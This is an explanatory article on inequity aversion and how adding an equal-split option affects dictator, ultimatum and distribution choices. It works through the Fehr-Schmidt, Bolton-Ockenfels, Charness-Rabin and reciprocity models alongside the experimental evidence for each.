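# Inequity aversion and the effect of an equal option on how people divide money

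## Allocations, menus and what counts as a reversal

Inequity aversion is a willingness to give up money to avoid unequal payoffs. Economists study it mostly by having people divide modest sums with strangers. Many people share when they don't have to, and some reject a small share and leave with nothing when the other person has kept too much. Economists usually model this as a preference that stays the same from one decision to the next. If that is right, a person's ranking of any two divisions does not depend on what other divisions are available, which experimenters can test.

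Suppose a person must choose between (10,2), which gives the chooser 10 and another person 2, and (8,5), which gives the chooser 8 and the other person 5. Each pair is an allocation, with the chooser's payoff first, and the allocations available in one decision make up a menu. Now suppose (6,6) is added to the menu. It is a balanced allocation, meaning that people get the same or nearly the same and that the other allocations on the menu are less equal. It is also an equal split, because the two payoffs match exactly. Compared with (8,5), it gives the chooser 2 less and the other person only 1 more, but some people will want it anyway. The question here is whether the presence of (6,6) alone can change how people choose between (10,2) and (8,5).

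### What can happen when (6,6) arrives

Suppose 60 of 100 people take (10,2) from the pair and 40 take (8,5). The table gives made-up results for 100 similar people who can also take (6,6).

| Result | (10,2) | (8,5) | (6,6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before (6,6) is available | 60 | 40 | – |
| Old shares fall in proportion | 48 | 32 | 20 |
| Old shares fall in new proportions | 35 | 38 | 27 |
| More people choose (8,5) | 30 | 50 | 20 |
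| More people choose (10,2) | 65 | 15 | 20 |

Any theory can explain why some people move to (6,6), since they may like it best. When the shares choosing (10,2) and (8,5) fall to 48% and 32%, they keep their ratio of three to two. Luce's choice rule, a basic model of choice described in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, gives this pattern. Each option has a value V, and the probability of choosing A from {A, B, C} is V(A) / (V(A) + V(B) + V(C)). Values of 6, 4 and 2.5 give shares of 48%, 32% and 20%. Under this rule, adding an option cannot put (8,5) ahead of (10,2), whatever the added option's value.

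In a real group, adding (6,6) may change the ratio of (10,2) to (8,5) choices, because the people who like (6,6) best may nearly all have chosen the same option before. For example, a group of 100 might split 60 to 40 in favour of (10,2) at first, then 35 for (10,2), 38 for (8,5) and 27 for (6,6) once (6,6) is added. The second split puts (8,5) ahead of (10,2), but this could happen without anyone changing their ranking, if 25 of the 60 people who took (10,2) and 2 of the 40 who took (8,5) preferred (6,6) all along.

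Cox, List and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Costs and Rational Choice*, discuss an experiment that List ran in 2007. When people could send up to $5 to a stranger, 71% of choices were to give something. When people could also take $1 from the stranger, this fell to 35%, and the rest either sent nothing or took the dollar. This contradicts the common models of social preferences, in which the people who took the dollar should have been the ones who would otherwise have sent nothing. It is still consistent with a fixed ranking, though an odd one, since someone may rank taking a dollar first, giving two dollars next and giving nothing last.

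A rise in the share of an old option breaks Regularity, the rule that adding an option cannot raise the probability that people choose an existing one. If the number choosing (8,5) rises from 40 to 50 after the equal option is added, at least ten people who would have taken (10,2) from the pair now take (8,5), even though (10,2) is still available. If the number choosing (10,2) rises from 60 to 65, at least five people have switched from (8,5) to (10,2). Hashidate and Yoshihara (2026) point out in *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* that Regularity holds in every random utility model, in which people pick whatever has the highest utility for them at the moment and utilities vary by chance or from person to person. So no mixture of people with fixed tastes can produce either rise.

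An added option can change the old options' shares relative to one another without violating Regularity, and this distinction affects how to read a large literature on added options. *Where are the context effects?* is a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, and it includes the attraction and compromise effects. In the attraction effect, an old option gains because the added one is worse than it in every respect. In the compromise effect, an old option gains because the added one makes it the middle choice. The old options' relative shares moved reliably, but their absolute shares moved only weakly for these two effects. A good part of what researchers call context effects may therefore be changes in relative shares, which fixed rankings can also produce.

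### Reversals and condition alpha

A person's preference reverses when they choose X over Y from one menu and Y over X from another that differs only in a third option. For example, someone who chooses (10,2) over (8,5) reverses that preference if they choose (8,5) once (6,6) is added. Choosing (6,6) instead is not a reversal, because they never chose (8,5) over (10,2).

The consistency condition behind this is condition alpha, from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. In words: if a person chooses an option from a large menu, the person also chooses it from any smaller menu that still contains it. Taking away things that the person didn't want should make no difference. In symbols, let C(T) stand for the options that a person is content to choose from menu T. Then:

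If S ⊆ T, then S ∩ C(T) ⊆ C(S).

Let T be {(10,2), (8,5), (6,6)} and let S be {(10,2), (8,5)}. If C(T) is {(8,5)}, then C(S) must include (8,5), so a person who chooses only (10,2) from S violates the condition. If C(T) is {(6,6)}, then S ∩ C(T) is empty, and any choice from S satisfies the condition.

Anyone who always picks the best option by a fixed ranking satisfies alpha (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entry on preferences), because an option that is at least as good as everything on the large menu is also at least as good as everything on part of it.

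C(T) can contain more than one option. A person who is indifferent between (10,2) and (8,5) may choose one today and the other tomorrow without violating alpha, but an experimenter who records a single choice per menu can't distinguish this from a reversal. People also make mistakes. An experiment that counts individual reversals therefore needs to measure how often people switch when the menu stays the same.

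Breaking alpha isn't always a mistake either. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. His best-known example, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, is a dinner guest who takes nothing when one apple remains in the basket but takes an apple when there are two. The second apple reverses the guest's choice between an apple and nothing, but only because the guest is being polite. Bossert and Suzumura keep a fixed ranking by letting a norm rule out certain options on certain menus, so the guest can't take the last apple and picks the best of what remains. The same approach could explain a person who finds (10,2) indecent only when (6,6) is available. A reversal is therefore evidence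 that the person isn't choosing by a fixed ranking of payoffs alone, but it doesn't show that the person is confused.

For a group, a reversal means that X has the larger share on one menu and Y has the larger share on the other. If the shares of X and Y shift from 60 and 40 to 35 and 38, the group has reversed, but perhaps no individual has. At least five people must have reversed if the shares shift from 60 and 40 to 65 and 15, even though X still has the larger share. A break of Regularity is therefore the better sign in group data that individuals reversed.

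### What group shares hide

Even a test of Regularity detects only some reversals. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose (10,2) and 40 choose (8,5), and that after (6,6) is added, 40 choose (10,2), 40 choose (8,5) and 20 choose (6,6). These totals would result if 20 people moved from (10,2) to (6,6) and everyone else stayed put. They would also result if 20 people moved from (8,5) to (6,6) and another 20 moved from (10,2) to (8,5), in which case a fifth of the group reversed.

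Averages can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making consistent people look inconsistent. Si (2026) observes in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that a 60% share for an option may mean that everybody chooses it with probability 0.6, or that 60% of people always choose it and the rest never do. In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, KitKat beat M&M's in 84% of choices and M&M's beat fruit snacks in 58%, but KitKat beat fruit snacks in only 61%. These figures would be strange for a single typical person, since KitKat ought to beat the weakest snack by the widest margin. But they can be reproduced by a mixture of people with fixed rankings: 58% rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then fruit snacks; 23% rank fruit snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's; 16% rank fruit snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat; and 3% rank KitKat first, then fruit snacks, then M&M's. Shi Xian Liew and colleagues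 found that earlier research on decision making had drawn wrong conclusions by ignoring individual differences (summarised in the Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging*).

One remedy is a within-subject design, which gives both menus to the same person. In a between-subject design, each participant sees only one menu. As List (2025) explains in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, a between-subject comparison yields two separate distributions of choices, while a within-subject comparison yields the joint distribution. The separate distributions are enough to tell whether adding (6,6) moves the shares and whether Regularity fails. Counting reversals requires the joint distribution, which shows how many people took (10,2) and then (8,5), how many took (10,2) and then (6,6), and so on.

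Counting reversals with a within-subject design rests on three further assumptions. Everyone must stay for both decisions, choices must not drift over time for unrelated reasons, and the earlier menu must not affect the later choice. List considers the last of these typically the hardest to meet. In the worked menu, a person who has just taken (10,2) may take it again to look consistent, or may notice that (6,6) is the only new option and guess what the experimenter is after. List also reports that people in within-subject experiments generally behave more as standard theory predicts and keep more closely to social norms. If so, these experiments probably undercount reversals.

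In an experiment by Filiz-Ozbay, Ozbay and Vu (2025), which Hashidate and Yoshihara discuss, 104 people instead assigned probabilities to different ways of dividing $10 in four menus, three of which were subsets of the largest. This made it possible to test Regularity for each person, and 42% violated it.

### The decisions that experimenters use

In the dictator game, one person divides money and the other must accept the division. The menu in the worked example is a small dictator game. Cox and colleagues trace the game in economics to Kahneman and colleagues, who in 1986 offered people a choice between splitting $20 evenly and keeping $18 of it; three-quarters chose the even split. In later experiments with real money, more than 60% of dictators passed something on, and the average gift was more than a quarter of the total. Cox and colleagues stress that this generosity is compatible with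 a fixed ranking of payoff pairs, because a person can rank (6,6) at the top. Only a comparison between menus can cast doubt on such a ranking, and the experimenter has to hold everything else constant. Korenok and colleagues (2014) kept the menu fixed, allowing every way of splitting $20, and varied who held the money at the start. Recipients ended up with $4.05 on average when the dictator began with all of it and $6.31 when the recipient did.

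In the ultimatum game, one person proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Responders often turn down offers of less than about 30% of the money. Proposers may be generous because they care about fairness or because they fear a refusal, so responders' decisions are clearer evidence of preferences. A responder offered 2 out of 12 chooses between (2,10) and (0,0), with the responder's share listed first, whether or not the proposer could have offered (6,6). A responder with a fixed ranking of allocations must therefore give the same answer in both cases. Sandbu (2007), in *Fairness and the roads not taken*, notes that people in fairness experiments sometimes reverse their choices between identical options when the outcomes possible elsewhere in the game change.

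A spectator divides money between two strangers and has no stake in the result. Both numbers in an allocation are the strangers' payoffs, so choosing (8,5) over (10,2) costs the spectator nothing, and self-interest plays no part in the decision. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, studied more than 65,000 spectators in 60 countries. Each made one real decision for two workers, according to an earlier presentation of the study, *Fairness across the world* (2020). Because each person decided only once, researchers can use such data to compare groups but not to detect reversals.

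People can also bargain freely over a list of allocations and get nothing if they fail to agree. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2021), in *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining*, measure the share of all pairs that agree on each allocation, counting pairs that reach no agreement in the total. An allocation's share can therefore rise because more pairs reach an agreement, even if no pair switches to it from another allocation.

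Some of Galeotti and colleagues' games include an exactly equal allocation, such as (80,80), and others include a nearly equal one. Someone who cares about the size of the gap should find (6,6) and (6.1,5.9) almost interchangeable. But an exact tie may stand out as the obvious place to settle, and it is easier to defend to the other person. Adding (6,6) to a menu introduces both an option with little inequality and the only option with none. An experimenter therefore needs a nearly equal allocation to separate the effect of low inequality from the effect of exact equality.

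Economists and psychologists explain the effect of (6,6) in four main ways. The first is that people have a fixed dislike of unequal payoffs. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt wrote this as a formula with one weight for being behind and another for being ahead. On this view, (6,6) can attract people without changing how anyone ranks (10,2) against (8,5). The second is that people on the receiving end judge an unequal offer by the equal offer passed over, so they resent an offer of 2 more strongly when the proposer could have offered 6. The third is that the available options set a standard of fairness, so a chooser finds (10,2) harder to take when (6,6) is also available. The fourth is that people favour the middle choice, and adding (6,6) puts (8,5) in the middle.

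## The view that people have a fixed dislike of unequal payoffs

On this view, people care about their own payoff and about the gap between it and other people's, and they weigh that gap the same way in every decision. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, wrote the version that most later work uses. When person i receives x_i and person j receives x_j, i's utility is:

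U_i = x_i − α_i · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i · max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Each "max" term equals the gap if the gap is positive and zero otherwise, so a person loses utility either for being behind or for being ahead. Alpha (α) is the loss per unit of being behind, which economists often call envy, and beta (β) is the loss per unit of being ahead, or guilt. Someone with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 values (10,2) at 10 − 0.25 × 8 = 8 and (2,10) at 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −2. Since (0,0) has a utility of 0, this person would rather both got nothing than accept (2,10).

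In a group of n people, i compares their payoff with each of the others and averages the gaps:

U_i = x_i − [α_i / (n − 1)] · Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − [β_i / (n − 1)] · Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0)

The sums run over everyone except i. Dividing by n − 1 keeps inequality from counting more just because the group is larger. A person with this utility function dislikes differences between their own payoff and each other person's, but doesn't mind inequality among the others.

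Fehr and Schmidt set two limits: β ≤ α and 0 ≤ β < 1. The first means that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead by the same amount. They support it with earlier survey-style evidence in which people ranked outcomes for themselves and a comparison person. The second rules out β = 1, because a person with that value would throw away a dollar to shrink their lead by a dollar, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A person who is behind will give up a dollar if this costs the other person at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $1.25 when α = 4, and some people in bargaining experiments seem to be that spiteful. Fehr and Schmidt also believe that some people enjoy being ahead (a negative β), but leave them out because including them would hardly change the outcomes of the games in the paper.

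The formula also needs a standard of equality. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that people's standards come out of complicated social comparisons, but for experiments they take the standard to be equal payoffs, because participants are strangers who arrive as equals and get their roles at random. This standard applies even when no equal allocation is available, so adding one does not change it.

### Dictators and responders

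Suppose a dictator has 1 unit of money and passes on a share s, up to a half. The dictator's utility is:

U = (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

Each unit given costs the dictator 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so giving raises the dictator's utility only when 2β is more than 1. The dictator therefore gives half if β is above 1/2 and nothing if β is below 1/2. A dictator should give an amount in between only if β is exactly 1/2.

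In the best-known dictator experiment, by Forsythe and colleagues in 1994, about 20% gave nothing, about 20% gave half and the other 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt say the data refute the prediction that dictators give either nothing or half. They suggest letting guilt grow faster than the gap between the payoffs. If the loss is β times the square of the gap, for instance, a dictator with β = 0.5 gives a quarter of the money.

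A responder who is offered a share s below one half gets s − α(1 − 2s) from accepting and 0 from refusing. Accepting is better when s is above

s′ = α / (1 + 2α)

The acceptance threshold is 0.2 of the total when α is 1/3 and 0.3 when α is 0.75, and it approaches 0.5 without reaching it as α grows. A responder always accepts half or more, because refusing would destroy their own share and, at most, remove a gap in their favour. An offer of 2 out of 12 is worth 2 − 8α to the responder, who refuses it if α is above 1/4.

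Neither calculation refers to an option that somebody passed up.

### What happens when (6,6) arrives

In the worked menu the chooser never gets less than the other person, so only β matters. The chooser's utility is 10 − 8β for (10,2), 8 − 3β for (8,5) and 6 for (6,6). The chooser therefore picks (10,2) when β is below 0.4, (8,5) when β is between 0.4 and 2/3, and (6,6) when β is above 2/3. The table shows one person from each range.

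| β | Utility of (10,2) | Utility of (8,5) | Utility of (6,6) | Choice from the pair | Choice from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 7.25 | 6 | (10,2) | (10,2) |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 | (8,5) | (8,5) |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 6 | (8,5) | (6,6) |

Everyone who moves to (6,6) has a β above 2/3 and would have taken (8,5) from the pair. Adding (6,6) therefore lowers the number of people who choose (8,5) and leaves the number who choose (10,2) unchanged.

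Any fixed ranking rules out a rise in the share of people choosing either old allocation when (6,6) is added. The Fehr-Schmidt formula also rules out a fall in the share choosing (10,2), because nobody can rank (6,6) first, (10,2) second and (8,5) last without a β both above 0.5 and below 0.4. A person with some other fixed taste could have that ranking. For example, someone who subtracts 5 from their payoff whenever there is a gap values (6,6) at 6, (10,2) at 5 and (8,5) at 3. So if (6,6) mostly drew people away from (10,2), that would count against the Fehr-Schmidt formula but not against fixed tastes in general. Squaring the gap in the formula doesn't change the prediction, since people who like (6,6) best still prefer (8,5) to (10,2).

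People also make mistakes, and economists usually allow for them with a logit rule. The probability of choosing an allocation with utility U is e^(γU) divided by the sum of e^(γU) over all the allocations on the menu. A high γ means that people nearly always choose what they like best, and γ = 0 means that they choose at random. This is Luce's rule with V = e^(γU). With γ = 1 and β = 0.5, adding the third allocation to the pair lowers the probability of choosing (8,5) from about 0.62 to 0.45 and the probability of choosing (10,2) from about 0.38 to 0.27. Both fall by the same proportion, so (8,5) remains 1.65 times as likely as (10,2).

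The prediction that (10,2) keeps its whole share holds only if people choose without error. With error, (10,2) loses some choices too, and if people also differ in β, adding (6,6) changes the ratio of (10,2) to (8,5) choices. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30% of people have β = 0, 30% have β = 0.25 and 40% have β = 0.6. With γ = 1, that population would split about 58 to 42 in favour of (10,2) when only (10,2) and (8,5) are offered, and about 51, 31 and 18 across (10,2), (8,5) and (6,6) when all three are. (8,5) loses a larger fraction of its choices because the people most likely to take it are also the most likely to be tempted by (6,6). If an experiment instead finds that adding (6,6) makes (8,5) gain on (10,2), this kind of guilt is a poor explanation.

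### Caring about one's share of the total

Bolton and Ockenfels (2000), in *ERC*, proposed a similar theory at about the same time. It assumes that people care about their own payoff and their share of the total, and that for any given payoff they are happiest when their share is 1/n, where n is the number of people. With two people, this is close to Fehr and Schmidt's theory. The chooser's share is 83% in (10,2), 62% in (8,5) and 50% in (6,6). If utility is the chooser's payoff minus k times the squared distance of the share from 1/2, people with k below about 20 take (10,2), those with k above about 150 take (6,6), and the rest take (8,5). Here too, adding (6,6) takes choices only from (8,5).

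In the Bolton-Ockenfels theory, a dictator barely minds a very small departure from an equal share, so one who likes money and can divide it finely should always keep slightly more than half. But many dictators give exactly half. The linear Fehr-Schmidt theory can explain giving exactly half but has trouble explaining gifts of a quarter. Engelmann and Strobel (2007), in *Preferences over Income Distributions*, conclude that neither theory fully explains behavior in the plain dictator game.

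The theories can lead to different predictions when three people are involved. Someone with an average income, grouped with one richer and one poorer person, already has a fair share by Bolton and Ockenfels's measure. By the Fehr-Schmidt measure, the same person dislikes both gaps and would want to tax the rich person to help the poor one.

### Why one set of tastes seemed attractive

Fehr and Schmidt were trying to explain why people share in bargaining games but accept extremely lopsided outcomes in experimental markets. In one market game, nine proposers each offer a share to a single responder, who can accept only the highest offer. Roth and colleagues ran this game in four countries in 1991, and in each country the responder was getting practically everything after five or six rounds. One could easily conclude that competition makes people selfish.

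Fehr and Schmidt show that the same people, with the same tastes, would still bid this way. A proposer who hates inequality can't prevent it by offering less, because another proposer's offer will win and leave the first with nothing. Bidding slightly more gives the proposer a chance of earning some money and of being ahead of the other proposers. Everyone reasons this way, whatever their α and β, so the offers climb until the responder gets everything. The outcome becomes fairer only when a single player can wipe out the payoffs, as the responder can by rejecting an offer in an ultimatum game.

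They then asked whether a single distribution of α and β could fit behavior in several games. From rejections in ultimatum games, they assumed that 30% of people have α = 0, 30% have α = 0.5, 30% have α = 1 and 10% have α = 4. Even a wholly selfish proposer should offer such responders a third of the money. Nine in ten would accept, so the proposer would earn 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 of the total on average. Offering a quarter would earn only 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45, and offering 4/9, which everyone accepts, would earn 0.56. They inferred the distribution of β from proposers' actual offers, about 40% of which were equal splits.

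The numbers also fit other games reasonably well. In a typical experiment on contributing to a common fund, a group of four can sustain contributions only if all four have a β above 0.5, and the chance of that is 0.4⁴, or under 3%. Contributions should therefore collapse, and 73% of people did contribute nothing in the final round. When members can pay to punish those who contribute too little, Fehr and Schmidt calculate that 61% of groups have the members needed to keep everyone contributing. About 80% of people in that experiment contributed everything. Fehr and Schmidt call the test crude, and it is, because they chose the distribution to fit one game and checked its fit to the others only roughly. Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked later criticized how the numbers had been used as evidence, and Fehr and Schmidt replied that the criticism was unfounded.

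With this spread of β, if nobody makes mistakes, the 60% of people with β of 0 or 0.25 take (10,2) from the worked menu, the 40% with β of 0.6 take (8,5), and nobody takes (6,6). A person with β = 0.6 would split a fixed sum equally, but here they prefer (8,5) because it pays them 2 more than (6,6) and leaves a gap of only 3.

### A fixed taste for totals and for the worst-off

A person may give money away without minding inequality at all. They may want the total to be large, or want to help whoever has least. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, built a model around these motives. Its version for n people is:

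V_i = (1 − λ)x_i + λ[δ · min(x_1, …, x_n) + (1 − δ)(x_1 + … + x_n)]

Here λ is how much person i cares about the group relative to themselves, and δ is the share of that concern that goes to the lowest payoff rather than the total. A person with λ = 0 is selfish, and a person with λ = 1 and δ = 1 cares only about the lowest payoff.

For two people, Charness and Rabin use a simpler form that covers both theories. The chooser puts weight ρ on the other's payoff when ahead and σ when behind, and the rest on their own. Fehr and Schmidt's person has ρ = β and σ = −α, so when behind they want the other to have less. Charness and Rabin's person has ρ ≥ σ ≥ 0 and never wants this, though they care less about someone who is doing better than they are. The chooser can't be behind in the worked menu, so the two models make the same predictions there, with ρ in place of β. Only a menu in which the chooser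 can fall behind can distinguish them.

Charness and Rabin tested many such menus in 29 short games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. In one dictator game, the chooser could take (400,400) or (375,750), for stakes of a few dollars. About half gave up 25 units to let the other person get twice as much as they did, which no one with the Fehr-Schmidt utility would do. When the same gain for the other person cost the chooser nothing, as in (400,400) against (400,750), 69% took the unequal allocation. The 31% who chose equality are the best evidence of envy in these games, although some may have cared about relative position. None of the 36 people who could choose (0,0) over (200,800) did so.

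That result from the last game is hard to reconcile with the account of rejection above. A responder with α above 1/3 should prefer (0,0) to (200,800) no matter who made the offer, and in ultimatum games many people do turn down a fifth of the money. Charness and Rabin's explanation is that those responders are punishing the proposer, and a dictator game has no proposer to punish.

They also counted how often each theory was right when it allowed only one of the two choices. In dictator games, the theory that people care about the total payoff and the worst-off person was right 54 times out of 62, and the theory that they dislike inequality was right 49 times out of 106. They warn that the result depends on which games they picked, and that their own model can't explain rejections in the ultimatum game without adding a motive to punish.

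A single set of weights, fitted to all the second movers' choices with a logit rule for error, had ρ at about 0.42 and σ at almost exactly zero. A chooser with ρ = 0.42 would slightly prefer (8,5) to (10,2), since the cut-off is 0.4. The estimate of σ suggests that an average person hardly cares, positively or negatively, about the payoff of someone who is ahead. But strong envy in a quarter of people and mild goodwill in the rest would also average out near zero.

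### The dispute over who prefers equality to a larger total

Other motives could also explain the results of most games that seem to show a dislike of inequality. *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) gives an example in which person 2 chooses how to divide money among three people. Choosing (8,8,8) over (9,8,4) reduces inequality, but it also raises the total and helps the poorest person. If (11,10,9) is also available, anyone motivated by their own payoff, the total or the poorest person's payoff should choose it, so anyone who still chooses (8,8,8) must want equality. The added option shows why people chose (8,8,8) without changing what they want.

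In their experiments, 586 first-year economics students in Berlin each made one choice among three allocations for three people. In most games the chooser's own payoff was the same in all three, so selfishness couldn't affect the choice. One menu, in German marks, was (14,4,5), (11,4,6) and (8,4,7), with the chooser's payoff listed second. The chooser is always the poorest of the three, and the average gap between the chooser and the other two falls from 5.5 to 4.5 to 3.5, so anyone with a positive α should choose (8,4,7). The total payoff also falls, from 23 to 21 to 19, while the lowest payoff is always 4. Of 30 people, 18 chose (14,4,5), two chose (11,4,6) and ten chose (8,4,7).

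Choices from another menu were stronger evidence against the Fehr-Schmidt theory. The chooser could get 7 in (16,7,5), 8 in (13,8,3) or 9 in (10,9,1). Selfish people and people within the Fehr-Schmidt limits should both choose (10,9,1), but only three of 30 did. Another 23 took (16,7,5), giving up 2 marks to leave a richer person and a poorer one better off. When the chooser was the richest person, with 12 marks in every option, the theory predicted (11,12,2) over (8,12,3) and (5,12,4). But 16 of 30 chose (5,12,4), which raised the poorest person's payoff from 2 to 4 and cut the other person's from 11 to 5.

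The Fehr-Schmidt theory predicted choices well, and much better than the Bolton-Ockenfels theory, in games where a middle-income chooser could redistribute from rich to poor. Engelmann and Strobel think it succeeded only because the same choice helped the poorest and reduced inequality. In their statistical analysis of all the games, the total payoff and the lowest payoff each helped to explain choices, and the Fehr-Schmidt measures added nothing once the lowest payoff was included. When they left the lowest payoff out, the Fehr-Schmidt measure became highly significant.

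Economics students learn early on that a larger total is a good thing, and may have chosen the subject because they already thought so. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, therefore repeated two of the games with other people. The results for the menu above, in which the chooser always gets 4, were:

| People | (14,4,5) | (11,4,6) | (8,4,7) |
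|---|---|---|---|
| 30 economics students, Berlin (the original) | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| 109 economics students, Munich | 58% | 15% | 28% |
| 83 other students, Munich | 25% | 20% | 54% |
| 36 other students, Zurich | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| 58 economics students, Zurich | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| 162 other people, Zurich | 33% | 15% | 52% |

The last row includes 62 bank and finance employees without a degree, who chose much as the law and medical students did. Across all the new experiments, economists were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick the most equal allocation, and women were about 10 points more likely. People's politics made almost no difference to their choices, which is surprising if the game measures what people think about redistribution.

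Fehr and colleagues also criticised the statistical analysis. In these games, the total, the chooser's own payoff and the two Fehr-Schmidt measures are arithmetically related, so the analysis must leave out at least one, and the conclusion depends on which. Leaving out the total makes the chooser's own payoff and the measure of envy highly significant. They published the argument in the *American Economic Review* as a comment, *Inequality aversion, efficiency, and maximin preferences in simple distribution experiments* (2006). Bolton and Ockenfels also published a comment that year, reporting that more people gave up money for equity than for a larger total. Engelmann and Strobel replied to Fehr and colleagues in the same issue, under the same title (2006).

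The new samples show that Engelmann and Strobel found a majority for the larger total largely because of whom they asked. People outside economics lean towards equality on that menu, but it is less clear that they choose equality for its own sake. Taking (8,4,7) also lowers the combined payoff of two people who are both ahead of the chooser, so someone who simply wants to do well compared with others would take it too. Charness and Rabin describe an experiment in which about 33% of people chose (600,600) over (600,900), but 11% also chose (600,400) over (600,600). So perhaps a third of the people who seem to want equality when they are behind would also push the other person below them.

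The results from the other menus also still stand, since Fehr and colleagues repeated only games in which the most equal allocation has the smallest total. They say that choosing an allocation like (16,7,5) can fit a dislike of inequality if guilt is allowed to be stronger than envy. This drops one of the two limits in the original formula.

### Do the weights describe actual people?

Fehr and Schmidt suggested testing their theory by estimating a person's α and β in one game, then checking whether those values predict what the same person does in another. Mariana Blanco, Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann did this in 2006 with 72 people, who played dictator, ultimatum, prisoner's dilemma and public good games. To measure β, they asked each person to choose between (20,0) and (x,x) for every whole number x from 0 to 20. A person who is indifferent at x has 20 − 20β = x, so β = 1 − x/20. Someone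 who starts to prefer the equal split at about 10 has a β of about 0.5, and someone who starts to prefer it at about 16 has a β of about 0.2.

Most people chose consistently within that task. Engelmann and Strobel's 2007 survey reports that 61 of the 72 never went back to (20,0) after choosing the equal split at a lower value of x. Their cut-offs ranged across the whole scale. Two people preferred (0,0) to (20,0), which takes a β of at least 1, five switched only at (20,20), and six never chose the equal split even then. The estimates did not support the idea that a person's Fehr-Schmidt weights stay the same from game to game. For 38% of people, β was larger than α, which breaks the model's limit on β, as choices of (16,7,5) also do.

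James Andreoni and John Miller had already found similar consistency in dictator games. They gave people between 8 and 11 budgets that differed in how much it cost to give, and about 98% chose in a way that some single, well-behaved utility function could produce. Of these people, 47% were wholly or nearly selfish, 30% tried to equalise payoffs and 22% tried to maximise the total. This is good evidence that people have some kind of stable tastes, but those tastes differ so much that no single formula fits everyone. It also bears only indirectly on the worked menu, because Andreoni and Miller changed the price of giving, and a person who responds sensibly to prices can still be influenced by the presence of an equal split.

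An experiment by Charness and Brit Grosskopf, cited by Charness and Rabin, tested the shape of the Fehr-Schmidt formula more directly. Each chooser received 600 regardless and picked the other person's payoff, anywhere from 300 to 1,200. Anyone with positive α and β should pick exactly 600, because their utility peaks there. Of the 108 people, 74% picked 1,200 and 10% picked 600, which suggests that few of them had a pure dislike of unequal payoffs. However, giving the other person more cost the chooser nothing, and someone whose α is close to zero would have little reason to insist on equality.

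Fehr and Charness each helped to build one of the rival models, but in *Social Preferences* (2023) they now agree on much of this. They report that a considerable majority of people in the wider population care about others' payoffs, out of altruism or a dislike of inequality. Some of the behaviour persists at stakes of up to $10,000. They also report that how much people mind inequality depends on whether it came from luck or merit, and that some evidence is very hard to explain by payoffs alone. For the worked menu, the fixed-taste prediction is therefore a reasonable first guess about who would like (6,6), but the evidence gives much weaker support to the claim that payoffs are all that matter.

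Fehr and Schmidt saw a problem of this kind in 1999. In an experiment by Sally Blount, some responders refused unequal offers even when a random device had made them, as a pure dislike of inequality predicts. But responders demanded more when a person had made the offer, so α seemed to change. Fehr and Schmidt answered that α can stand partly for anger at a proposer's intentions, and that it should stay constant as long as a person makes the offer. On their account, responders should treat an offer of 2 out of 12 the same way whether or not the proposer could have offered 6, because a person chose the offer in both cases. But rejection rates depend on what else the proposer could have offered.

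## The view that an unequal offer is judged by the equal offer passed over

A responder offered 2 out of 10 may object to the division itself, or may object that the proposer could have offered 5. The Fehr-Schmidt formula captures only the first objection. Economists call the second motive reciprocity. Fehr and Schmidt's later survey, *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (2006), defines a reciprocal person as someone who answers seemingly kind acts with kindness and seemingly hostile acts with hostility. Such a person cares about why the other person acted, so the same payoffs can lead to different responses. Both kinds of responder refuse 2 out of 10, but the inequity-averse one does so to remove the inequality and the reciprocal one to get back at the proposer.

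Reciprocity in this sense doesn't mean doing someone a favour in the hope of getting one back. Experimenters usually have strangers play once, so the responder gains nothing later by refusing.

### How unkind is an offer of 2 out of 10?

A theory of reciprocity needs a measure of kindness. Matthew Rabin suggested one in 1993, which compares what a person gives with what they could have given. Rabin's theory covers games in which both people choose at the same time. In 2004 Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger adapted the idea to games in which one person moves after the other, as in the ultimatum game. Their benchmark lies halfway between the most and the least that the proposer could have given the responder, leaving out options that waste money:

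kindness of an offer = responder's payoff − ½ · (highest available payoff + lowest available payoff)

Suppose a proposer with 10 to divide offers 2, and both people expect the responder to accept any offer.

| The proposer's other possible offer | Benchmark | Kindness of offering 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| 8 | 5 | −3 |
| None | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | +1 |

The responder ends up with 2 and the proposer with 8 every time, but offering 2 can be unkind, neutral or even kind. The responder's utility combines this with money:

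U = own payoff + Y · (proposer's kindness) · (responder's kindness in return)

Y is the strength of the responder's taste for reciprocity. The proposer expects to get 8, so the responder's kindness in return is 0 for accepting and −8 for refusing. Accepting is worth 2, and refusing is worth −8Y times the proposer's kindness. If the proposer passed over an offer of 5, the proposer's kindness is −1.5, so refusing is worth 12Y and responders with Y above 1/6 refuse. If the proposer passed over an offer of 8, the proposer's kindness is −3, so refusing is worth 24Y and responders with Y above 1/12 refuse. Nobody refuses when the proposer had no other offer or only a worse one. Refusals should therefore be most common when the proposer passed over 8, however Y varies among people.

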